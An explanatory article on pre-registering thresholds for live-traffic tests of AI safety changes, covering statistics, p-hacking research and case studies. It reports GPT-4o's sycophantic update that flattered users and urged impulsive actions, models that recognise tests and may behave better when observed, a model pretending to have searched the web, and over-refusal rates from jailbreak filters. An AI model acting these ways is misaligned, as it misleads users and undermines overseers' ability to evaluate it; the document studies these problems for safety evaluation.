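# Pre-registering success criteria and regression limits for live-traffic tests of AI safety interventions

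## What is a pre-registered live-traffic test of a safety change?

A pre-registered live-traffic test of a safety change is a randomised experiment that a developer runs on the real users of an AI system to find out whether a change meant to reduce harm does so, and what it makes worse for ordinary users. Some users keep the current system while others get the changed one, and the developer compares how often each group receives unsafe replies, refusals and useful answers. Software companies call this an A/B test and each group an arm. Before seeing any outcomes, the developer pre-registers the test by depositing a written plan in a dated record that nobody can alter. The plan states how large the improvement has to be, how much worsening elsewhere is acceptable and how the analysis will run.

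### Safety interventions and the production baseline

A deployed chatbot combines a trained model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages) and often smaller programs that monitor the conversation. Agents, which run code, send messages or take other actions on a user's behalf, have the same parts. A safety intervention is a change the developer makes to any of these parts to reduce harm.

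One kind of safety change is a filter, such as the classifiers described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. These small AI systems monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block content that looks harmful. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. In the second version, a detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

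A developer can also retrain the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to respond better to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot.

The production baseline is the system users get now, with all its existing safeguards. The candidate is that same system with the safety intervention added. Any percentage reduction depends on its starting point. A developer already running Anthropic's first filter would measure the second against 4.4%, not 86%. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, OpenAI estimated that its update produced 65% fewer undesired replies in real traffic than the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations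 found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o, an older model. The two figures use different baselines, conversations and methods of judging, so one can't be used to check the other.

An arm that only resembles production can also mislead. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a Microsoft News test in which a configuration error removed the search box from both arms. User satisfaction dropped badly but equally in both, so the team noticed the problem only when it compared the test users with ordinary production users.

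### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a safety change first on a fixed set of test prompts that they give to each new version. They choose hard prompts because a set on which every model scores 100% can't distinguish between models. The failure rate on such a set therefore differs from the failure rate in use, as OpenAI warned when it published its results. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the company estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% on the test set and about 80% in traffic. For self-harm, the reductions were closer, at 61% on the test set and 65% in traffic. Only about 0.01% of all ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

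Sometimes test-set results don't match even the direction of change in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared results on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had previously led models to misbehave, with the models' later behaviour in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while in real use such replies fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Neither model failed on the extremism prompts, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. The test set matched the direction of the real change in 16 of 27 such comparisons. Among the 13 where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it matched in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

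Part of the trouble may be that models can often tell a test from a real conversation. Williams and colleagues found that a GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of production transcripts. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Over-refusal, the declining or blocking of harmless requests, depends even more on who is asking. The same filter will block few people in a recipe app and many in an app for virologists, so its error rate means little without a particular mix of requests. Anthropic reported that its first filter raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that its second refused 0.05% of them during a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some harms also appear only when people react to the responses by rephrasing, giving up or not coming back. Microsoft's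 *How to Evaluate LLMs* states that offline evaluation cannot measure how a change helps or hurts users in production.

Comparing real traffic before and after a launch would give real rates but would not isolate the effect of the change. In the data of Williams and colleagues, misbehaviour rates often moved more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of that movement. OpenAI's 65% figure for self-harm has a related weakness, because the company rolled out other safeguards along with the new model. Randomised arms that run over the same weeks are exposed to the same news events, school holidays and software updates, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce points to the intervention.

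Test sets still have a clear advantage for studying rare, severe harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, puts the limit of the company's traffic-based method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. To find rarer failures, a developer has to use prompts designed to provoke them. Live tests have a similar limit, because if a harm never occurs in an arm, the developer has nothing to count.

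### Two kinds of threshold

A success criterion is the improvement, set as a number in advance, that the candidate must be shown to achieve. A regression constraint is the largest worsening of some other outcome that the developer will accept, also set in advance. The candidate must satisfy both. Software companies call the protected outcome a guardrail metric, and Microsoft advises computing a core set of these metrics in every experiment on a product, whatever feature it tests.

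A safety change needs both success criteria and regression limits. A filter that blocks every reply would meet any success criterion, because it reduces unsafe replies by 100%, but nobody would use the product. Regression limits alone aren't enough either, because a filter that blocks nothing would meet them all without preventing any harm.

A safety filter that blocks few queries overall can still block nearly all queries on one subject. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The filter also caught people asking about their own lab results. An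 August update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing.

Developers often don't publish measurements of a safety change's side effects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked a reported bypass of the company's cybersecurity safeguards in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic may well have made the right trade-off, but outsiders can't judge that without the missing figure.

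### A running example

The following example is invented, and so are all its figures. A developer runs a general-purpose chatbot and has built a new filter for it. Under the production baseline, 50 of every 100,000 conversations contain an unsafe reply, and the developer expects the filter to bring that down to 30. The thresholds are these:

| Outcome (invented figures) | Production baseline | What the test must show | Kind of threshold |
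|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 50 per 100,000 conversations | a reduction of more than 20% | success criterion |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1.0% | a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points | regression constraint |
| Task completion | 80% | a fall of less than 0.5 percentage points | regression constraint |

The decision rule is to launch the filter only if the candidate meets the success criterion and both regression constraints.

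The limits look strict as percentages but still allow many failures. Over a million conversations with one harmless request in each, the filter should prevent 200 unsafe replies. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in refusals would turn away 1,000 harmless requests, and a fall of 0.5 percentage points in completion would leave 5,000 more tasks unfinished. Completion needs its own constraint because a candidate can avoid refusing and still give an answer too vague to help.

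### The statistics in plain words

Two arms will differ a little even if they run identical software, because chance decides which users land in each arm and what they ask. Microsoft describes testing a change to how its Edge browser stored some data, which users should not have noticed. A key measure of engagement still fell, with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in a hundred. Nothing else in the data explained the drop, so a false alarm was plausible. A company that runs thousands of tests will see many such results.

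The null hypothesis is the claim that the developer tries to rule out with the data. For the success criterion in the running example, it is that the filter reduces unsafe replies by 20% or less. The false-positive rate is how often the developer would declare success if the null hypothesis were true. All tests in the example are one-sided, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A filter that reduced unsafe replies by exactly 20% would wrongly pass one time in twenty, and a useless filter would pass far less often.

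A confidence interval is a range of effects compatible with the data. Suppose the developer collects 100,000 conversations in each arm and finds 50 unsafe replies under the baseline and 30 under the candidate. The best estimate is a 40% reduction, but with so few events the 90% confidence interval runs from about 12% to about 59% (if the conversations are independent of one another). Such intervals miss the true value in 10% of repeated experiments, 5% on each side, so the lower end corresponds to the one-sided test. Here the lower end is above zero but below 20%, so the developer has shown that harm fell, but not that it fell by enough. With 400,000 conversations per arm and the same rates, the lower end would rise to about 27%, and the filter would meet the criterion.

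Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. With 100,000 conversations per arm, a filter that cut unsafe replies from 50 to 30 would meet the success criterion only about one time in three, so a failed test of that size would be weak evidence against the filter. The developer in the example wants an overall power of 80%, which requires a much larger test.

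Regression constraints reverse the usual null hypothesis. For refusals, the null is that the filter has raised the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points or more, and the developer must collect enough data to rule that out. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A common mistake is to conclude that the filter did no damage because the test found no significant increase in refusals. Suppose a small pilot with 10,000 harmless requests per arm records refusal rates of 1.00% without the filter and 1.05% with it. The difference is nowhere near significant, but the 90% interval runs from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.28, so the pilot cannot rule out an increase almost three times the limit.

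Published safety reports can leave the same doubt. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that a new feature, which gives the model short notes on earlier warning signs, improved safe responses on difficult test cases by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also checked ordinary chats and found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the notes. But it stated no margin in advance, and readers cannot tell how large a loss of quality the check would have caught.

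### Where the practice comes from

The practice of registering a test in advance comes from medicine. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to enter a clinical trial in a public registry before enrolling the first patient if they want its member journals to publish the results. Drug researchers also developed the non-inferiority test, for new treatments that need only be about as effective as the old one because they are cheaper or gentler.

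Randomised comparisons on live users come from the software industry. Microsoft had run its internal Experimentation Platform for more than 14 years when it published its advice on trustworthy tests. Teams there state a hypothesis and choose their metrics before they start, calculate statistical power, and expose perhaps 1% of traffic to a change before moving to 5% and then 10%. Microsoft's advice does not include submitting the plan to an outside registry.

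Williams and colleagues pre-registered forecasts about real chatbot traffic, not a randomised test of a safeguard. They deposited predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, and fixed their hypotheses and scoring rules there before looking at the outcomes. They reported that the data did not support their primary hypothesis, which was that their forecasting method would do better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

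## Why set the criteria before the data arrive?

Because Williams and colleagues had deposited their primary hypothesis beforehand, readers could see that it failed. A developer with no such record can analyse the data several ways and present the most flattering analysis as the one it had planned. This is easy to do, even by accident, and a reader who has only the final report can't detect it.

### How choosing afterwards produces success

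A live test produces far more numbers than a launch decision needs. In the running example, the developer could count unsafe replies per conversation, per message or per user. It could use the whole test period or drop the first week, on the grounds that users were still getting used to the filter. It could include all languages or only English, and keep or remove accounts that look automated. Those choices alone allow 24 analyses of one outcome, and a sensible person could defend any of them.

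Suppose the filter does nothing, and the developer checks 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance that all 20 correctly show no effect is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 64%. Real metrics tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers the chance of a false success, but the expected number of false successes is still one.

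An announced success is more likely to be real if the developer chose the metric before the test. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 filters do nothing. If each developer names one metric in advance and runs a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 35 useless filters and 240 useful ones will pass, so 13% of the successes will be false. If each developer instead picks the best of 20 independent metrics after the test, about 450 useless filters will pass. Even if all 300 useful ones pass too, 60% of the successes will be false.

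The developer can also move the threshold. In the running example, an interval of 12% to 59% fails the 20% criterion, but a developer who had never written that number down could claim that the target was 10% and that the filter had beaten it. The developer could also loosen a regression constraint, raising the limit on extra refusals from 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points after seeing that the filter exceeds the original limit.

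This can happen without anyone cheating. A team may sincerely believe that the first week of data is unreliable, and never notice that it would have kept that week if the results had been better. Fixing the analysis beforehand removes the opportunity to make such choices after seeing the results. Under the running example's decision rule, a team also gains nothing by adding metrics, because the filter must pass all three named tests.

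### Whether commercial testers do this

In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) looked for p-hacking in 2,101 experiments run in 2014 on Optimizely, a commercial platform for comparing versions of a web page. P-hacking means adjusting an experiment or its analysis until the result looks statistically significant. Optimizely's customers could check their results every day and stop whenever they liked, which itself raises the false-positive rate. The researchers compared experiments that had just reached 90% confidence with those that had just missed it. Reaching 90% should not affect when someone stops an experiment unless they are stopping because of the result. They estimated that 57% of experimenters near that threshold were p-hacking, and that this raised the share of false results among their significant ones from 33% to 42%.

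These estimates depend on the analysis. A revised version of *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 73% of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and that this raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40%. Neither version measures the effect of choosing among metrics, although the experiments tracked 4.67 goals on average and one tracked 70.

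By contrast, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no evidence of p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. The analysis covered more than 16,000 p-values across all the outcomes that the firms measured, and simulations indicated that it would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking. The paper suggests that firms may have learned to test properly and that economic incentives may favour honest results. The Optimizely data also predate the tools that the platform introduced in 2015 to protect customers who check their results repeatedly.

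Even without p-hacking, many significant results are false positives because most tested changes have no effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, an analysis of 2,766 experiments, estimated that about 70% of the effects tested were zero and that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false positives.

It is unclear how often companies p-hack their A/B tests, and none of these data come from tests of safety changes. There are reasons to expect the problem to be worse in safety tests. A shop that adopts a useless page design stops looking for a better one, and Berman and colleagues estimate the average loss at 1.95% of the measured outcome. A chatbot developer that launches a useless filter loses little revenue and can still advertise the filter. With only 50 unsafe replies in 100,000 conversations, it may never notice from ordinary use that the filter doesn't work. Berman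 and colleagues also note that the people who run a test often have their own reasons to want a positive result, such as an advertising agency assessing its own campaign or an employee worried about looking incompetent. A team that has spent six months building a safeguard has similar reasons to want its test to succeed.

### What happened when heart trials had to register

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large randomised trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the trials, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov,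 a public registry, before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Seven of the earlier papers did not name a main outcome.

In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the one they had declared. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have appeared successful, not far from the earlier 57%.

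Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations for the drop. The later trials were no more likely to compare a new drug with an effective existing one, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier trials. Industry support was common in the later trials and would be expected to make success more likely. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, and their caution is justified. The sample is small, and every registered trial is also a recent one. Over the same period, ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute became more involved in running the trials.

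*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, the early heart trials succeeded unusually often, as we would expect from selective reporting. But the later ones succeeded unusually rarely, so registration probably wasn't the only thing that changed.

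### Studies that stop and figures that flatter

A company can also choose which studies to finish. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), internal documents recorded that people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for US school districts suing Meta allege that the company then ended the research and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage.

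Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. LegalReader quotes him as saying it was a pilot designed to overcome expectation effects and that it failed to do so. People who already thought Facebook was bad for them may have felt better after leaving simply because they expected to. This is a real difficulty, since participants know they have left Facebook. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* noted in July 2026 that nobody had tested the claims at trial.

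An outsider can't tell whether the method failed or the result was unwelcome. A registered plan could have settled much of that by stating how Meta would judge whether expectation effects were under control and what it would do if they weren't.

The school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), also illustrates how much the choice of metric matters. In a public report, Meta estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. In an internal survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% reported seeing suicide or self-harm on the platform in the previous week. The plaintiffs call the public figure misleading, but both could be accurate. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules, somebody who sees 140 random posts in a week has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does. A developer that chooses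 between these measures after seeing the results can report either that almost no content breaks the rules or that about one user in fifteen saw suicide or self-harm content in a week.

The brief gives only the plaintiffs' case, and Meta says it quotes documents selectively. It includes testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and well-being at Instagram, that it was generally difficult to make safety changes that might significantly reduce growth or daily users. If that is right, the pressure to protect growth also affects regression limits, because a safety team that fears rejection has a motive to choose whichever measure shows the smallest downside for users.

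### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users to win their approval. The sycophancy included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had tested the update on real users before launch.

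*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by two New York Times reporters (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is the fullest account of that test. Engineers built many versions of the model, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good too.

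OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.

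The company therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

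OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Pre-registering the A/B test would not have prevented this launch by itself. OpenAI usually judged such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If it had registered success criteria based on those metrics, HH would probably have met them, and OpenAI would have launched it with more confidence. Registration stops a developer from choosing among results, but it doesn't add tests for harms the plan leaves out. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs ratings before using them to help judge it, and a model can do well in both training and testing by flattering people.

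Registering a separate test for each component would not have helped either if the harm came from the combination. The school districts allege a similar problem at Meta. Their brief cites an internal slide recording more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021, 17 of which made safety worse, and a former employee's testimony that Meta did not test whether the changes interacted.

But writing a plan might have changed the outcome in other ways. A plan with regression constraints has to list what could get worse, and sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Someone asked to review the list before the test might have noticed that sycophancy was missing.

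A plan would also have required OpenAI to decide in advance whether more daily use was good. The company told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But in an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more, but it was reason enough not to count a rise in daily use as a clear success.

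Finally, a plan could have given the expert testers a definite say, for example by requiring a delay if more than a quarter of them objected. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. But without a rule about how many objections would block a launch, the people who want to launch will still be weighing the testers' doubts after seeing the good numbers.

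### Objections to registration

As some critics point out, registration does not make a hypothesis worth testing. A developer can register a criterion that almost any filter would meet, or count unsafe replies with a lenient grader, and pass while following the plan exactly. But registration lets people criticise the criterion before the result is known. In the running example, someone who thinks a 20% improvement is too small can say so while the developer still has time to run a larger test. The same complaint is much easier to dismiss after the test has succeeded.

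A fixed plan also doesn't have to discourage people from looking for things they didn't expect, because it only limits which findings count as confirmed. The registered heart trials still reported their 12 unplanned benefits. If the filter in the running example turns out to work much better for new users, the developer can report that as a lead and test it on fresh data. But the second test takes time, and if the lead is real, some users will receive unsafe replies that an earlier launch would have prevented.

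An unplanned finding of harm should be able to pause a launch, even though an unplanned finding of benefit can't justify one. The users who complained about GPT-4o's sycophancy were reporting a problem that the metrics didn't cover, and it would have been absurd to ignore them because no plan mentioned it. But an unplanned finding of harm shouldn't decide the launch by itself, because it may be a false alarm. A team that checks 20 unplanned measures of user experience for a harmless filter has up to a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent regression, and an opponent of the filter could use that to block it. The sensible response is to investigate, and usually to collect more data on that measure.

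Written plans are also easy to ignore. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the company launched a sycophantic model anyway because no test connected the guideline to the launch decision. The school districts' brief quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, writing in 2019 that he was worried by the gap between the company's public commitments and its internal actions. Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but an AI developer that departs from its plan faces no comparable penalty. A public plan at least makes the departure visible, provided somebody compares the report with the plan. If the developer registers refusals as a constraint and then reports only task completion, any reader who checks can see the switch. A developer that changes its plan honestly can date the change and explain it.

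The most damaging objection is that private plans don't prevent selective publication. Suppose a company tests 20 useless filters, each under a strict plan with one metric and a 5% false-positive rate. The chance that at least one passes is again 64%. If the company publishes that test and drops the other 19, it has followed every plan and still misled the public. Kaplan and Irvin chose large medical trials partly because they are hard to hide, and about 88% of those they traced had been published. A/B tests are cheap and private, and in the Optimizely data, the average experiment came from an account that had already run 364 others.

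A private record still protects a developer from fooling itself, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the published results. To earn their trust, the developer has to disclose at least the existence of each test before it starts and report the result whatever it is. Developers may reasonably fear that a detailed plan for a safety filter would help people get around it. They could publish only a title and a date at first and keep the rest sealed until the test is over. Outsiders could then count how many tests had started and how many never had results published.

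## Which baseline, and what kind of comparison?

A registered plan has to name the baseline and the type of comparison as well as the thresholds. A developer that leaves either open can later choose the option that makes its results look better. Even an honest developer can get misleading results, because some designs can't measure how users react and others can't separate the effect of the change from other events at the same time.

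There are six main designs. They differ mostly in who receives the candidate's replies:

| Design | What the developer does | Who receives the candidate's replies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Runs the candidate beside the live system and records its decisions | Nobody | No user reacts to the candidate |
| Replay | Regenerates replies in past conversations | Nobody | The setup may differ from production |
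| Staged rollout | Gives the candidate to a small share of users and watches for trouble | Perhaps 1% to 10% of users | Too few conversations to count rare harms |
| A/B test | Assigns users at random to baseline or candidate for a fixed period | Often half of the users in the test | People and information cross between arms |
| Holdback | Launches to everyone except a small random group | Almost everyone | Slow when harms are rare |
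| Before-and-after comparison | Launches to everyone and compares with an earlier period | Everyone | Other things change too |

### One filter, three baselines

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the technical account of Anthropic's second filter. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 they ran it as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which means that it judged real queries without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them. They compare this with the 0.38% reported for the first filter in 2025, but a table in the same paper lists refusal rates on production traffic for earlier systems as well. Those rates offer two other baselines:

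| Baseline | Baseline rate | New filter | Ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, as reported in 2025 | 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.13 | 87% lower |
| Anthropic's later version of that design | 0.073% | 0.05% | 0.68 | 32% lower |
| The two-stage system just before the new one | 0.036% | 0.05% | 1.39 | 39% higher |

Anthropic's public summary gives only the 87% figure, which is the least suitable of the three comparisons. Its baseline, the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 sampled conversations for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The other two baselines also have problems because, according to an appendix, the refusal rates came from each system's first week in production, so they cover different weeks and probably different mixes of users.

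For a launch decision, the right baseline is whatever users have now. If they have the two-stage system, the new filter would refuse about 14 more queries in every 100,000. That increase may be well worth accepting, since it is far below the running example's limit of 100 in 100,000 and the new filter also needs much less computing power. But readers couldn't learn about the increase from the 87% figure.

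The 0.05% flag rate also includes correct blocks, because Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's summary, however, describes the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries. If a fifth of the flagged queries were real attempts to get weapons information, the over-refusal rate would be 0.04%. The flag rate would also rise in a month with more attackers, and fall if the filter started to miss attacks. To measure over-refusal, somebody has to read and label a sample of the flagged queries.

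Anthropic could have avoided most of these difficulties by running the old and new filters on the same queries during the same month, which a shadow deployment allows.

### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, every request goes to both the baseline and the candidate. The user gets the baseline's reply, and the developer stores what the candidate would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training software by trial and error, describes shadow mode as passive and A/B testing as active. For most safety-critical systems, it recommends starting with shadow mode and moving to live exposure only once the developer has bounded the risk.

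For a filter, shadow mode takes few resources and is very precise, because both systems judge the same requests. Suppose the developer in the running example shadows the new filter on a million harmless requests. The baseline refuses 10,000 of them, and the filter would block 600 more. The rise is 0.06 percentage points, and only those 600 requests contribute uncertainty, so the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.056 to 0.064. An A/B test with a million requests in each arm would give an interval from about 0.04 to 0.08, because each arm gets different people with different requests. Both intervals are below the limit of 0.1 points, but the shadow interval is about six times narrower.

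Shadow mode can't record how the 600 people would have responded to a refusal. Some would have rephrased and got their answer, and others would have given up or gone to a competitor. In the shadow run they all received the baseline's reply, so the developer learns almost nothing about how the filter would affect task completion. The flag count may also differ from what a live filter would produce. An attacker whom the filter would have stopped can continue and may trigger several more flags, while a real refusal might have provoked ten rephrased attempts. Counting flagged users as well as flagged messages limits this problem.

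A retrained model is harder to shadow than a filter. The developer has to pay to generate a second reply that nobody reads, and from the second message onwards the user is responding to the baseline's replies, not the candidate's. If the model is an agent, the developer can't let the candidate actually send emails or delete files, and so has to either stop the shadow run or simulate the action's result.

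Shadow mode can still reveal faults that tests in isolation miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots, which were tested first in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed an average of 17 more cases of drift from policy per run, and 8 cases of unstable retrying that the sandbox had missed completely. The sandbox had already caught every failure to recover from errors, so shadow mode helped only with some types of fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, where staff can check a language model's output before anyone acts on it.

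### Replaying past conversations

Replay doesn't need live traffic. Williams and colleagues took recent conversations with an earlier GPT-5-series model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader (a model that labels replies) measured the share of unsafe replies, which the researchers used as a forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for two earlier models retrospectively.

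Replay was better than hard prompts at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, especially when the change was large. For the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and hard prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right in 20 and hard prompts in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were rougher. Most were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

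The running example requires much more accuracy than this. A fall from 50 unsafe replies to 30 is a factor of about 1.7, and the 20% criterion is a factor of only 1.25. A developer that compared a replayed candidate with the real baseline could easily mistake typical replay error for success.

It is better to replay both systems on the same conversations, because an error that affects both equally will cancel out. Williams and colleagues' figures on violent wrongdoing suggest that this often works, but not reliably:

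| Release | Change in real traffic | Change in replay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 44% fall | 45% fall |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 26% rise | 58% fall |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 36% fall | 39% fall |

For GPT-5.1, replay understated both models' rates by about a quarter but predicted the reduction almost exactly. For GPT-5.2, replay predicted a large improvement, but the real rate went up. Replay may not be the only cause of that mismatch, since the real figures compare two periods and other things changed between them.

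Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the cause of the errors. Any gap between the replayed and real rates in this test has to come from the replay setup, such as a tool that behaves differently than it does in production. The setup was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Any developer can run this check on its production baseline before trusting a replay of the candidate.

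Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a file or web page may have changed since the original conversation. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services.

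Replay is useful partly because models rarely recognise it as a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Outsiders can use the method too. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

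But replay covers only one reply, so, like shadow mode, it can't show what users do next. It also covers only the conversations that the developer can use. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If a filter mostly blocks people who upload their own medical results, a replay without attachments won't show that.

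Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, draws on his work at Spotify to set out when a developer could skip the live test and rely on offline results. The developer needs a record of past changes of the same kind, showing that the ones which looked better offline also did better with users. Agreement between graders and human judges isn't enough. When he applied the idea to 183 past changes in the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of a website's A/B tests, the relationship between offline and live results was weak even though both had been measured precisely. Under his rule, all 183 would have needed an A/B test. Those changes had nothing to do with safety, and OpenAI's 12 out of 13 is more encouraging, but a few model releases are far too short a record for the developer of a new filter to rely on.

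### Small staged rollouts

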